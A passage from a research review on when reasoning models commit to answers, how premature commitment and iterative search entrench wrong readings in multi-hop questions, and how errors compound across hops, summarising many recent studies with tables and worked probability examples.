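For example, if the probability after successive sentences is 0.30, 0.35, 0.93 and 0.95, the boundary is the third sentence, where the probability increases most. Every chain has a largest increase, so its size matters. In gpt-oss-20b's answers to mathematics questions, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

They tested three models on mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. They left out chains where the model could answer correctly without reasoning or where reasoning added little confidence. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, compared with 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

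In many chains, before the boundary, the model reached other answers with some confidence and then dropped them. On MATH-500, a set of math questions, these chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the model's confidence in its answer stayed high, even when it wrote that it was checking or doubting its work.

Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. When they changed 50%, the answer stayed the same in 72% of runs for the later numbers and 27% for the earlier ones. The setup made answers somewhat more likely to survive changes to the later numbers, because the model still had its early reasoning intact. When the early numbers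 changed, it had to answer without any later steps that might have corrected them. The later steps also had some effect, since changing half of their numbers altered more than a quarter of the answers.

Settling early seems to depend on the task as well as the model. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. On easy recall questions, they could read the final answer from the models' activations long before the text revealed it. The models showed more genuine reasoning on difficult multi-hop science questions. Backtracking appeared almost only in responses where the answer predicted from the activations also changed substantially, so it was usually more than a stylistic habit.

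Early signs of an answer do not always appear, however. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar test on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, a classifier identified the final multiple-choice letter 29.4% of the time, barely better than the 26.7% it would have scored by always guessing the most common letter. Its accuracy reached 91.5% only at the end. The test used a smaller model and a different classifier, and one of its planned controls failed, so it is weak evidence against Boppana and colleagues' result for large models.

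A model that can give an answer has not necessarily settled on it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore records both when a model can first produce the right answer and the point from which that answer stays right at every later check.

### Premature confidence

A model may favour its final answer before it starts reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the chain of thought. At each point, they had the model answer several times and recorded how often its answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. A steady rise in agreement suggests that the reasoning contributed to the answer. If agreement is already high at the start, the model shows premature confidence. This differs from premature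 commitment, which depends on how a model handles evidence that should have changed its choice.

Gai and colleagues sorted reasoning chains from two 32-billion-parameter models by the rank correlation between confidence and position, and classed those below 0.4 as premature. This test is imperfect because confidence that moves up and down without a clear trend also gives a low correlation. They then used another model, o3-mini, to look for flaws in the chains, such as contradictions and unsupported conclusions.

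| Benchmark | Flaws per chain, premature confidence | Flaws per chain, gradual confidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The gap is large on common-sense questions and small on MuSR, the benchmark most like multi-hop questions. Gai and colleagues report that the pattern held on the other three benchmarks for every cut-off between 0.4 and 0.8, but they do not include MuSR in that claim. Premature confidence is therefore a weak sign of flawed reasoning on tasks that resemble multi-hop questions.

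The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning. In one question, the model had to choose which idea James might dislike, given that he thinks of criminal justice as a computer program. It wrote that he would probably favour "control model", then answered "manual", the option it had preferred at every checkpoint.

Gai and colleagues also trained models to build confidence gradually. During reinforcement learning, they measured how often a model could give the correct answer at six points in its reasoning. They multiplied the six rates by 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5, and subtracted the sum from the reward. The sum is 0 for a chain that is equally accurate throughout. It is −0.7 for a chain whose accuracy rises evenly from 0 to 1, so subtracting it increases the reward.

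On hard puzzles that ask for a target number made from four given numbers, accuracy rose from 19.1% with ordinary training to 61.1%. Some of this 42-point gain came from rewarding wrong attempts that had reached the right answer partway through. When Gai and colleagues removed this reward, the gain fell to 24 points. Accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4% on an easier version of the puzzle, and by 2.9 to 5.8 points on science questions. Before this training, larger Qwen3 models showed more premature confidence than smaller ones.

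### From settled answers to settled readings

These experiments mostly use clear questions with one right answer. Self-conditioning should also occur with ambiguous multi-hop questions, because it follows from how models generate text. The Mia Sara example shows it at the first hop of a multi-hop question. But the model's error there was a false birth date, while a model that reads "Mustang" as a Ford has not stated anything false.

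In mathematics, a wrong step often leads to a contradiction or an impossible result, which gives the model a reason to go back. The Ford branch gives no such reason because it leads to a sensible answer. Qwen3-235B-A22B's ability to overcome flawed first steps may therefore not help it return to a reading it has dropped. Thinking mode may not help either, since a model that reworks the question may choose Ford again. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point with a theoretical model of reasoning, in which a sub-question that does not address the remaining error leaves it uncorrected.

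The timing probably does not carry over either. Scalena and colleagues measured when the final answer became stable, but a model can settle on a reading much earlier. With the Mustang question, it could commit to Ford in its first sentence and not settle on the best-selling Ford pickup until its last. The commitment boundary would then fall near the end, long after the model had dropped the guitar reading. Training for gradual confidence has the same limitation, because confidence in the F-Series could rise gradually even if the model never considered Fender.

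The finding that later steps contribute little comes from problems where the model receives no new information after the question. A search tool can supply new information, such as a page about Fender's Mustang guitar after the model has chosen Ford's car. Scalena and colleagues did not test tasks with tools, and they note that a commitment boundary may not exist there or may take a different form. Their results therefore do not show that a model would ignore such a page.

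Liao and colleagues' method of choosing first steps could make the problem worse. "Ford makes the Mustang" and "Fender makes the Mustang" are both correct, so a reward model's correctness scores don't show which reading the asker meant. If the more familiar statement gets a higher score, the method could remove every chain about guitars before the vote, which matters most when the asker wants every valid answer.

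*The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (2021) comes closer to testing a choice between readings. It gave models sentence openings whose grammar was temporarily ambiguous, then sampled many endings. The endings followed more than one interpretation, and clarifying words often shifted them toward the right one. This suggests that a model can keep several readings open while it reads, and that writing one down narrows them. However, these were older models completing single sentences, with no first hop of their own to stay consistent with.

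*Hidden Commitment* gave small models two documents that supported incompatible answers. The models could process the disagreement and still give only one side, even when the prompt asked them to disclose any conflict. In a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, one direction in the activations tracked which document the answer relied on, and steering along it changed the choice. A model given two documents about different Mustangs would face a similar choice, although both documents could be true.

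Researchers could use Bigelow and colleagues' method to measure commitment to a reading more directly by recording which reading each completion follows as well as its final answer. For the Mustang question, they could let the model write "Ford" and count the completions in which it still considers the guitar. Repeating the count after adding a search result about Fender would show how much new evidence can lead the model to reconsider.

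## How a chosen reading steers search

A search tool can reinforce a wrong reading as well as correct it. The tool brings in text that the model did not write, but the model writes the queries, and after the first hop each query usually names whatever the model has already settled on.

### The retrieval loop

Suppose a model with a search tool takes "Mustang" to mean the car. Ford becomes the bridge entity, and the next query is something like "Ford best-selling pickup". The search returns pages about the F-Series truck. These match the query well, so the Ford reading looks right, and the model either answers or writes another query about Ford. No page about Fender turns up, because every query was about Ford.

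The way search tools rank passages explains this. Kang and Li (2026), in *DeFT-RAG*, write the usual method as:

Rₖ(q, C) = the k passages p in C with the highest s(e(q), e(p))

Here *q* is the query, *C* is the collection of passages, *e* converts text into a form a computer can compare, and *s* measures similarity. The original question does not appear in the formula, so once the query contains "Ford" and no longer contains "Mustang", a page about Fender's guitars ranks low even if the asker meant the guitar.

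The pages about the F-Series are also poor evidence for the Ford reading. Suppose the query returns them with probability 0.95. It does so equally often whether the asker meant the car or the guitar, so if the Ford reading started at 0.8, Bayes' rule leaves it there:

P(Ford | pages) = (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.95) = 0.8

When a model searches using its chosen reading, the pages it finds reflect that choice. If it becomes more confident after reading them, it is treating them as independent support. A search for "maker of the Mustang" is more informative because it could return the company that fits each reading.

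A single search with the original question would avoid the loop, but it often misses pages about a bridge entity that the question does not name, such as Mack Rides in the Lost Gravity example. On three-hop questions from MuSiQue, Kang and Li found that a single search retrieved every needed passage 7% of the time, compared with 19% to 41% for iterative methods. Iterative retrieval works because its queries can name the bridge entity, but this also means that a wrong bridge entity can redirect the whole search.

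A system can also introduce a wrong entity when it plans its search. LogicRAG, one of the systems tested, writes its sub-questions before it searches. Asked who owns the record label of the guitarist on the *Top Gun* theme, it planned to look up the composer's label and never looked for the guitarist. It then answered with the owner of the wrong label.

### The author of *The Hobbit*

*THOR* (Ling, Xu and Sun, 2026) uses an invented example to show how such a chain can look sound. The question is "Which university did the author of The Hobbit attend?"

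A user asks which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. At the first hop, the system searches for the author, retrieves a page about Peter Jackson, who directed the films, and wrongly identifies him as the author. At the second hop, it searches for the university Jackson attended, retrieves biographies of him, and answers with an institution from one of them. The correct answer is Oxford, where the book's author, J. R. R. Tolkien, studied.

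The first step lacks real support. The page mentions Jackson's prominent name close to *The Hobbit*, which makes him a plausible answer, but he directed a film of the book and did not write it. The evidence supports each later statement. A checker that compares the second answer with the biographies would approve it, because both the biographies and the sub-question are about Jackson.

After each hop, Ling and colleagues' own system, THOR, checks whether the retrieved text mentions the entity in the sub-question, whether the answer is the right type, and whether the text supports the answer. The second hop passes all three checks because the text mentions Jackson, a university is the right type of answer, and the biography supports the answer. To catch the mistake, THOR would have to detect at the first hop that the page does not name Jackson as the author.

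Ling and colleagues also measured two kinds of drift on MuSiQue. The frame shift rate is the share of steps whose sub-question differs in meaning from the one in the dataset's breakdown. The anchor shift rate is the share of hops where the retrieved text does not mention the entity in the sub-question. For CoRAG, which searches repeatedly, frame shift rose from 2.1% on two-hop questions to 29.4% on four-hop questions, while anchor shift rose only from 17.0% to 20.7%.

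The second hop of the Peter Jackson chain would count as a frame shift but not as an anchor shift, since the retrieved text mentions Jackson. This mistake can therefore occur even when the query and evidence agree well. Measuring frame shift catches it, but requires the correct breakdown of the question, which a system doesn't have when it answers a real user.

### Misheard names

Speech-recognition errors can show what happens when a search starts from the wrong name. In *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness*, Bao (2026) converted 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets to synthetic speech in four English accents, then transcribed the audio with speech-recognition software. Bao tested four retrieval methods on the transcripts and compared the results with those for the original written questions.

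The simplest method searches once. A second, IRCoT, alternates search and reasoning for up to three rounds. A third searches once but uses an entity graph, which links documents through the people and things they mention. The fourth combines repeated search with the graph. The table gives results for the largest drop, which was on the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset with a Nigerian-accented voice. Scores are F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1. The last column divides each gap by the score on the written questions.

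| Method | Written question | Transcribed speech | Gap | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 0.468 | 0.331 | 0.137 | 29% |
| Repeated search | 0.516 | 0.339 | 0.177 | 34% |
| Entity graph | 0.583 | 0.421 | 0.162 | 28% |
| Repeated search with entity graph | 0.645 | 0.450 | 0.195 | 30% |

The combined method lost the most on the transcripts but still scored 0.450, against 0.331 for single search. Most of that lead comes from the graph, which scored 0.421 alone. Repeated search without the graph scored only 0.339, so speech errors removed nearly all of its advantage over single search.

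Bao concludes that the more complex methods amplify transcription errors. In absolute terms, their scores fell more than single search's on all three datasets. As a share of the original score, the combined method's loss on 2WikiMultiHopQA was almost the same as single search's, but repeated search without the graph lost a larger share than single search on every dataset.

The number of rounds also matters. Bao varied it on HotpotQA and measured the gap between written and transcribed questions each time.

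| Rounds of repeated search | Gap without graph | Gap with graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.104 | 0.116 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.142 |
| 5 | 0.115 | 0.131 |

One round did not amplify the error, and without the graph it slightly reduced the gap. Bao attributes this to the first results, which can contain the correct name for the model to use in its next query. By the third round, the gap had grown with both retrievers. The rise from 0.116 to 0.142 with the graph is the stronger evidence, because the changes without it are small for 1,000 questions. The gap narrowed after five rounds mostly because the score on written questions fell by 0.007, while the score on transcripts rose by 0.004.

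Later rounds of search can lose useful information, as in a question about whether *Hanuman Patal Vijay* or *Young and Dangerous: The Prequel* has the older director. In the transcript, the first title became "Honourable Peter Vijay". With the graph and a single search, the word "Vijay" still led to the right part of the graph, and the system earned half credit. With repeated search, the system built its follow-up query around "Honourable Peter Vijay" and scored zero.

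A misheard name may be easier to notice than a wrong reading but harder to correct. "Honourable Peter Vijay" is not the title of a real film, so poor search results could alert the model to a problem, while a search for Ford works normally and gives no such warning. However, the correct film title is missing from the transcript, whereas the word "Mustang" remains in the question and the model could return to it. Bao's results show that repeated search can entrench a bad starting point, but because of these differences, they don't show how often this happens with ambiguous questions.

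### Errors in research agents

In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of errors in complete agent runs. They ran each of 465 tasks from three benchmarks with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in each of two agent frameworks, which produced 2,790 trajectories. They divided each trajectory into spans, stretches of work with a single local goal, such as finding a source or comparing candidates.

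Two language models proposed spans that might contain errors. Two human experts, drawn from a pool of seven, then read each trajectory and accepted, changed or added labels. A span counted as an error only if it affected the path to the answer, by introducing a mistaken, unsupported or premature judgement, building on one from an earlier span, or turning one into the final answer. The experts did not count failed searches, tentative guesses or mistakes that the agent later corrected. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of the labelled trajectories for TELBench, a test of how well automatic checkers find the error spans.

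Of the 2,790 trajectories, 67.7% contained at least one error span. Error spans appeared in 97.3% of the trajectories that ended in a wrong answer and 36.9% of those that ended in the right one. These percentages imply that about half of all trajectories failed, and that roughly a quarter of those with an error span still reached the right answer.

The 97.3% figure is unsurprising, because the experts could see the correct answer and a failed run nearly always has a span that commits to a wrong one. The 36.9% figure is more informative. In one successful run, the task was to find the title of an essay by a historian who had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported that Alexis Peri fitted this description, but the trajectory contained no searches supporting this. The main agent repeated the claim as verified and gave the correct title. An agent can therefore commit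 to a claim without evidence and still answer correctly, and scoring only final answers would not reveal this.

In failed runs, first errors clustered at the very beginning and very end of the trajectory. The early errors fit the pattern of the *Hobbit* example, where a bad choice at the first hop directs everything that follows. The late errors suggest a different problem, in which the agent researches competently but draws a conclusion its evidence does not support.

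Wang and colleagues also compared error rates across types of activity. Only 2.9% of retrieval spans were errors, compared with 60.5% of spans in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of spans in which it wrote its final answer. The retrieval figure is low partly because, under the labelling rules, a careful search for facts about the wrong person is not counted as an error. The decision that led to the search is counted instead.

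The experts' labels covered 18 causes of error. Evidence gaps were the most common, but runs with them failed less often than runs with some of the rarer causes, including anchoring, where an agent keeps favoring an early candidate answer. This may be because an unsupported claim can still be true, whereas an agent anchored to the wrong candidate has to abandon it to succeed. The link between anchoring and failure is only a correlation, and anchoring may be more common on tasks that are difficult for other reasons.

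### The snooker match

One of the failed runs shows anchoring in detail. The agent had to identify a snooker match and report the players' combined points. The clues concerned the players' breaks (points scored in one visit to the table), the year the loser turned professional and the month the referee became an international referee. The correct total was 1,419.

| Span | What the agent did | Error? |
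|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tried several players and events, then proposed the 2021 UK Championship final without checking all the clues | Yes |
| 2 | Looked up scores and statistics for that final | No |
| 3 | Called the match a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao Xintong turned professional | Yes |
| 4–6 | Searched for the date when Ben Williams became an international referee | No |
| 7 | Found no December date, but accepted Zhao's year as the loser's, although Zhao won the match | Yes |
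| 8 | Finished with the same match despite the unmet clues | Yes |

Spans 2 and 4 to 6 are reasonable searches, but they all concern the match the agent had already chosen. It never went back to look for other matches that fitted the clues. It found the year 2016 for Zhao, which falls within the range the question gives for the loser. This seemed to confirm the choice, although the year belonged to the wrong player.

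Unlike the Mustang question, this one has a single intended answer, and the agent's wrong choice conflicted with several clues. The agent therefore had reasons to reconsider but did not, which makes this a case of premature commitment.

In another run, the correct answer was pears and bananas, but the agent treated a partial description of a painting, which mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, as a complete list of its fruit. The agent later searched for the arrangement of pears and bananas in the painting, which gave it a chance to recheck the list. Instead, it concluded that the painting contained no bananas and that the question was probably mistaken.

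Such errors are also hard to trace afterwards. Most automatic checkers that read the snooker trajectory in one pass flagged span 7, which mixes up the winner and loser, and missed the choice in span 1. Wang and colleagues' checker, DRIFT, lists each claim, looks for its support and follows its later use. Across TELBench, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at finding the first error from 11.3% to 24.1%, the best result in their main comparison.

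### When repeated search helps

Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026), in *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, provide the main evidence that repeated search can improve a model's course. They tested eleven models on chemistry questions of one to four hops, drawn from a dataset of 1,186. Average accuracy was 37.2% without any documents. It rose to 69.1% when the models received exactly the paragraphs they needed, and to 80.9% when they had to find the evidence themselves in up to five searches.

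Every model did better with repeated search than with the complete evidence. GPT-4o gained the most, from 56.3% to 82.0%. But the models also wrote a partial answer before each new query when searching, so they did more reasoning. To separate the effect of searching from that of the extra reasoning, Astaraki and colleagues gave three models the complete evidence again and asked them to reason step by step.

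| Model | Complete evidence | Complete evidence, step-by-step reasoning | Repeated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.32% | 78.08% | 81.96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.13% | 81.45% | 84.49% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 73.27% | 83.22% | 86.09% |

Step-by-step reasoning accounts for roughly four-fifths of the improvement. The remaining 3 to 4 percentage points are a better estimate of what repeated search adds. That gain is still notable because the comparison condition already included all the necessary evidence.

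Complete evidence sometimes beats repeated search, however. *PRISM* (Nahid and Rafiei, 2025) compared retrieval methods on four benchmarks of questions about Wikipedia and news articles. On all four, models given exactly the right evidence scored higher than models using any of the retrieval methods. Its own system gathers evidence in several rounds and then answers in one step, so it does not give the model the intermediate reasoning that helped so much with the chemistry questions.

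Astaraki and colleagues argue that repeated search helps partly because models correct their early ideas. They checked whether each new query included a key entity, such as a compound, from the previous partial answer. Models dropped these entities most often at the second search, at a rate of 47.2% for GPT-4o, and the rate declined from the third search onward. They interpret this as models discarding weak first guesses and then settling on the right chain.

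This evidence is indirect. The same paper defines a dropped entity as a sign of "a loss of working memory", so the measure cannot distinguish a useful correction from a model losing track. A falling rate of dropped entities at later steps shows that models keep to one chain of entities, but not whether that chain is right. A direct test would check whether the first guess was wrong and whether the new query led to a better guess.

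They call it a "distractor latch" when a run settles on the wrong chain and its searches keep returning a similar but incorrect chemical family, such as benzylic compounds when the question requires phenoxyl compounds. On questions that models could not answer from memory, average accuracy was 84.8% without a distractor latch and 30.9% with one. The rate of distractor latches ranged from 11.1% of questions for GPT-5 to 24.2% for Mistral Large. Harder questions probably account for some of the 54-point difference in accuracy, since they are more likely to send a search in the wrong direction.

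Search can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. On average, models using repeated search got 6.7% of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly from memory. The rate ranged from 2.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 14.1% for Mistral Large.

Models can also answer wrongly after retrieving the right document. For 87.3% of the wrong answers, the retrieved text contained the correct entity or claim, but the models chose a different entity, merged several or gave a vague answer. Similarly, a search might return a page about Fender without changing an answer about Ford.

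### What favours correction

The speech and chemistry studies are compatible because they make different comparisons. Bao measured how much each method's performance dropped when a question contained the wrong name, while Astaraki and colleagues compared methods on correctly worded questions. Repeated search can raise overall accuracy while doing more damage in the minority of runs that start badly.

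A model is more likely to correct itself when the wrong branch leads to a visible problem. In the chemistry questions, each hop requires a specific property or relationship, and a search about the wrong compound will often fail to find it. The unmet clues in the snooker run were similar warning signs, so a visible problem helps only if the model acts on it.

It also helps if the original question remains available and correct. At each step, the chemistry system showed the model the question, its previous queries and partial answers, ten new passages and up to two passages from each earlier search. A model can use these to check its current direction against the question. In the speech study, the mistake was in the question itself, so rereading it could not recover the missing name.

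The best time for correction seems to be early. In Bao's experiment, one round of repeated search did not widen the gap, but three rounds did. In the chemistry study, models changed entities most often at the second search and less often after that. However, accuracy was lower when models stopped before they had enough evidence (61.5%) than when they stopped at a suitable point (74.2%).

None of these studies tested questions with several valid readings, so applying their results to the Mustang question requires some inference. A first search in the asker's own words could return both Ford and Fender, which would let the model notice the second reading. Once the query names Ford, every later search is likely to succeed. If the question instead asked how many magnets the best-selling pickup contains, the last search about Ford would return no sensible answer, and the model would have a reason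 to reconsider its reading.

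## How errors accumulate from hop to hop

People use the word "compound" for three different ways that errors can build up along a chain of reasoning. A model can make a fresh mistake at each hop, make one early mistake that every later hop inherits, or grow more confident in a wrong branch the longer it follows that branch. Adding hops raises the chance of a fresh mistake, but not the chance of a misreading at the first hop.

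### Fresh errors, inherited errors and growing confidence

Suppose a model gets each hop wrong with probability *e*, whatever happened at earlier hops, and a single mistake spoils the answer. Its chance of answering a question of *k* hops correctly is then:

success = (1 − e)ᵏ

With *e* = 0.1, this gives 0.9 for one hop and 0.656 for four.

The formula leaves out any chance of correction. Let *r* be the recovery rate, the probability that a run on a wrong branch returns to a right one at the next hop. Let *s*(*i*) be the probability that the run is on a right branch after hop *i*, starting from *s*(0) = 1. Then:

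s(i) = s(i−1)(1 − e) + (1 − s(i−1))r

The first term covers runs that were on a right branch and stayed there, and the second covers runs that were on a wrong branch and returned to a right one. With *r* = 0.3, the success rate after four hops rises from 0.656 to 0.782. In longer chains it levels off at *r*/(*r* + *e*) = 0.75, where as many runs return to a right branch as leave one.

Suppose the model misreads the question at the first hop with probability 0.1, never recovers from a misreading, and makes no other mistakes. Its success rate is 0.9 whether the chain has two hops or twenty. If it also makes fresh errors later, misreading still eliminates 10% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, however long the chain is.

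| Hops | Fresh errors, no recovery | Fresh errors, recovery rate 0.3 | One possible misreading at the first hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.782 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.754 | 0.900 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 0.750 | 0.900 |

The columns are close together at two hops, so longer questions distinguish these processes much better. If misreadings at the first hop cause most failures, accuracy should start low and stay flat as hops are added.

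Growing confidence does harm by lowering the recovery rate *r*, not by making a right answer wrong. Suppose a model starts with odds of four to one for Ford and doubles those odds after each successful search about Ford. After three searches, its confidence has risen from 0.80 to 0.97, but the chance that the asker meant Ford is still 0.80, as in the retrieval loop. The more confident model has less reason to go back. If *r* starts at 0.3 at the second hop and halves at each later hop, success after four hops is 0.72 instead of 0.78.

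Getting the next hop right does not correct an earlier error. To recover, a model that has settled on Peter Jackson as the author of *The Hobbit* must return to the first hop, find Tolkien and then redo the search for a university.

### How the number of branches grows

If each of *k* hops allows *m* readings, there are up to *m*ᵏ combinations, or 16 for four hops with two readings each. Far fewer usually survive, because some combinations make no sense, such as a guitar pickup made by Ford, and others end when a search finds nothing that fits. Two readings may also lead to the same entity, which merges their branches.

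If each hop has *m* readings and a fraction *q* of the continuations survives, the expected number of branches after *k* hops is (*mq*)ᵏ, which grows only when *mq* is greater than 1. With two readings per hop and 60% of continuations surviving, about two of the 16 combinations remain after four hops. The low branch counts in DEEPAMBIGQA also suggest that few combinations usually survive.

Accuracy also depends on whether the ambiguities are linked. If a question has two unrelated ambiguities and a model resolves each correctly 80% of the time, it gets both right 64% of the time. In the Mustang question, choosing Ford or Fender also settles what "pickup" means, so the model faces one choice and gets both words right 80% of the time. Multiplying accuracy rates across hops would overstate the risk of error here.

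### Where chains first fail

For *CofCA*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) rewrote Wikipedia passages with invented facts so that models could not answer from memory. They then examined 20 four-hop questions that GPT-4 got wrong. GPT-4 failed at the first sub-question in nine cases, at the second in five, and at the third or fourth in four, though these counts add up to 18, not 20. Wu and colleagues estimate that roughly half of the wrong answers went wrong from the start.

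Even if every hop had the same error rate, more chains would fail first at hop one than at hop four, because a chain reaches hop four intact only if the first three hops were correct. GPT-4 answered 42.3% of the four-hop questions exactly, which corresponds to an error rate of about 0.19 per hop. At that rate, about seven of 20 failures would begin at the first hop. The nine observed are not clearly more than that in so small a sample, so they do not show that the first hop is especially risky.

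The same caution applies to longer runs. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, most of them on research questions. In the main group of 88 runs, the fault that caused the failure typically occurred 18% of the way through. But if every step in a 30-step run had a 10% chance of error, the median first error would come at step 7, just under a quarter of the way through. Some early faults are therefore expected even if early steps are no more error-prone than later ones.

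The annotations also show that inherited and new errors occur together. In 74 of the 95 runs, later steps reused the mistaken belief or plan. In 34 runs, a second error with a separate cause also contributed to the failure. Because every run in the sample failed, the data cannot show how often models recover from errors.

*Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of 967 four-hop questions checked by human reviewers, separates the two most clearly. One question asks which political party in the home country of the author of *Candida* was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven candidates. The answers to the four hops are Bernard Shaw, Ireland, 35 and Fine Gael.

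Gu and colleagues tested each hop twice, once with the correct answers to earlier hops and once with the model's own. Without a chain of thought, the average error rate at the fourth hop was 28.3% with correct earlier answers and 33.0% with the model's own. Inherited errors added 4.7 points, about a seventh of the total. Gu and colleagues conclude that errors amplify along the chain, but the fourth hop was harder than the others to begin with. The questions may also understate how much errors carry over, since some hops do not depend on the one before. In the *Candida* question, for example, getting the author wrong does not affect the answer about the number of committees.

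Even when models could answer all four sub-questions separately, they got the full question right only about 60% of the time without a chain of thought. Writing out a chain of thought added 21.9 points. The formula (1 − *e*)ᵏ would predict 100% accuracy here because it has no term for failing to connect facts the model knows.

### After a wrong hop

A model can get an early hop wrong and still answer correctly. In *HopPG*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a small model to write a short program at each hop to select a table cell or a piece of text. When the first program was wrong, the second program and the final answer were still right 60.2% of the time. However, a program counted as wrong if it differed from the reference program, which is a strict standard. In one example, the first program selected the same cell twice instead of two different cells, and the next hop still worked.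 The model also received the original question again at the second hop, so it did not depend entirely on its first result.

In *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues, 2025), human annotators checked 1,080 answers from six models hop by hop. Almost all correct answers came from chains in which every hop was right. DeepSeek-R1 was the main exception, with high accuracy on MuSiQue despite many flawed chains.

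Wu and colleagues' two-hop results let us calculate how often the second hop failed after a right first hop and after a wrong one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, report the same comparison for agents working on software and operating computers, based on 2,518 runs with human-verified labels.

| Task | Next step wrong after a right step | Next step wrong after a wrong step |
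|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions, GPT-4 | 36% | 61% |
| Two-hop questions, o1-preview | 25% | 66% |
| Software engineering agents | 3.0% | 40.4% |
| Computer-use agents | 5.3% | 58.1% |

In every row, a step is more likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong, contrary to the assumption that errors are independent. Some of the gap reflects difficulty, since a confusing passage can cause errors at both hops. In an example from Wu and colleagues, the second sub-question already names the correct bridge entity, so the question-answering rows may not show the full effect of passing on a wrong name.

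The last column shows how often a right step followed a wrong one, which is not the same as the recovery rate. Rahman and colleagues labelled a step by whether it was reasonable given what the agent knew at the time, so a right step can still be on a wrong branch. For computer-use agents the figure was 41.9%, and using it as the recovery rate with *e* = 0.053 would make the recovery model level off at 0.89. But these agents solved only 19% of tasks after a first mistake. Software agents solved 72%, because failing tests exposed errors that the agents had missed. A run that has wrongly chosen Ford gets no such signal, so the software figure is probably a poor guide to ambiguous questions.

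Inherited mistakes also made up more of the total as runs went on. A language model judged 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run to be new, compared with 39% in the last third. Yet about 43% of the failed runs went wrong gradually, with no single turning point, so one decisive early error does not explain them.

### The weakest hop

One difficult hop can matter more than all the others, which the simple formula misses because it gives every hop the same error rate. If three hops each succeed 95% of the time and the fourth succeeds 60% of the time, the chain succeeds 51% of the time. Making the three easy hops perfect would raise this to 60%, while raising the hard hop to 95% would raise it to 81%. In an ambiguous question, the hard hop is often the one where the model has to choose a reading.

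Zhang, Meng and Collier (2026), in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, describe a "weakest link effect", which the first version of the paper called a law. They gave models 18 documents, two of which contained the facts needed, and varied where those two appeared. Ministral-8B answered 29.7% of MuSiQue questions correctly when both were among the first six documents and 18.7% when both were in the middle six. With one in each group, it scored 21.5%, below the 24.2% average of those two scores and closer to the lower one.

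Their interpretation is that the least visible fact limits the whole chain, but independent hops would give nearly the same figures. If the model found each document independently, the split arrangement should score about 23.6% (the square root of 0.297 × 0.187), only about two points above the observed 21.5%. Qwen2.5-14B showed similar gaps of one to two points when one document was at the beginning. The result supports paying attention to the worst hop, but it is weak evidence that hops combine in any way other than simple multiplication.

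Most of the loss in accuracy came from models overlooking a document. Telling them which two documents to use raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 4.8 to 11.5 points when both documents were near the end of the input. Qwen3-8B in thinking mode did as well with all 18 documents as with only the two it needed. Most of the models were small, and their task was ambiguous about where to look, not about what the question meant.

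### The dispute over exponential decay

The formula (1 − *e*)ᵏ is also central to a wider argument about whether language models can be reliable over long outputs. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, trace the pessimistic version to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. In that version, if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 tokens has only a 37% chance of being fully correct, and for longer answers the chance soon approaches zero. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) similarly argues that a small error rate per step leads to near-systematic failure when agents attempt long tasks.

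The same mathematics has an optimistic side. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* rearranges the formula to find the number of steps *H* that a model can complete with success rate *s*, given accuracy *p* per step:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, *H* is about 7 steps when *p* is 0.9, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Small gains in per-step accuracy therefore allow much longer tasks. This derivation assumes that per-step accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves. The first assumption conflicts with the self-conditioning that the paper found in models without thinking mode.

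Arbuzov and colleagues object that most tokens carry little risk. They separate *k* key tokens, where the model makes a consequential decision, from the rest of an output of *n* tokens:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

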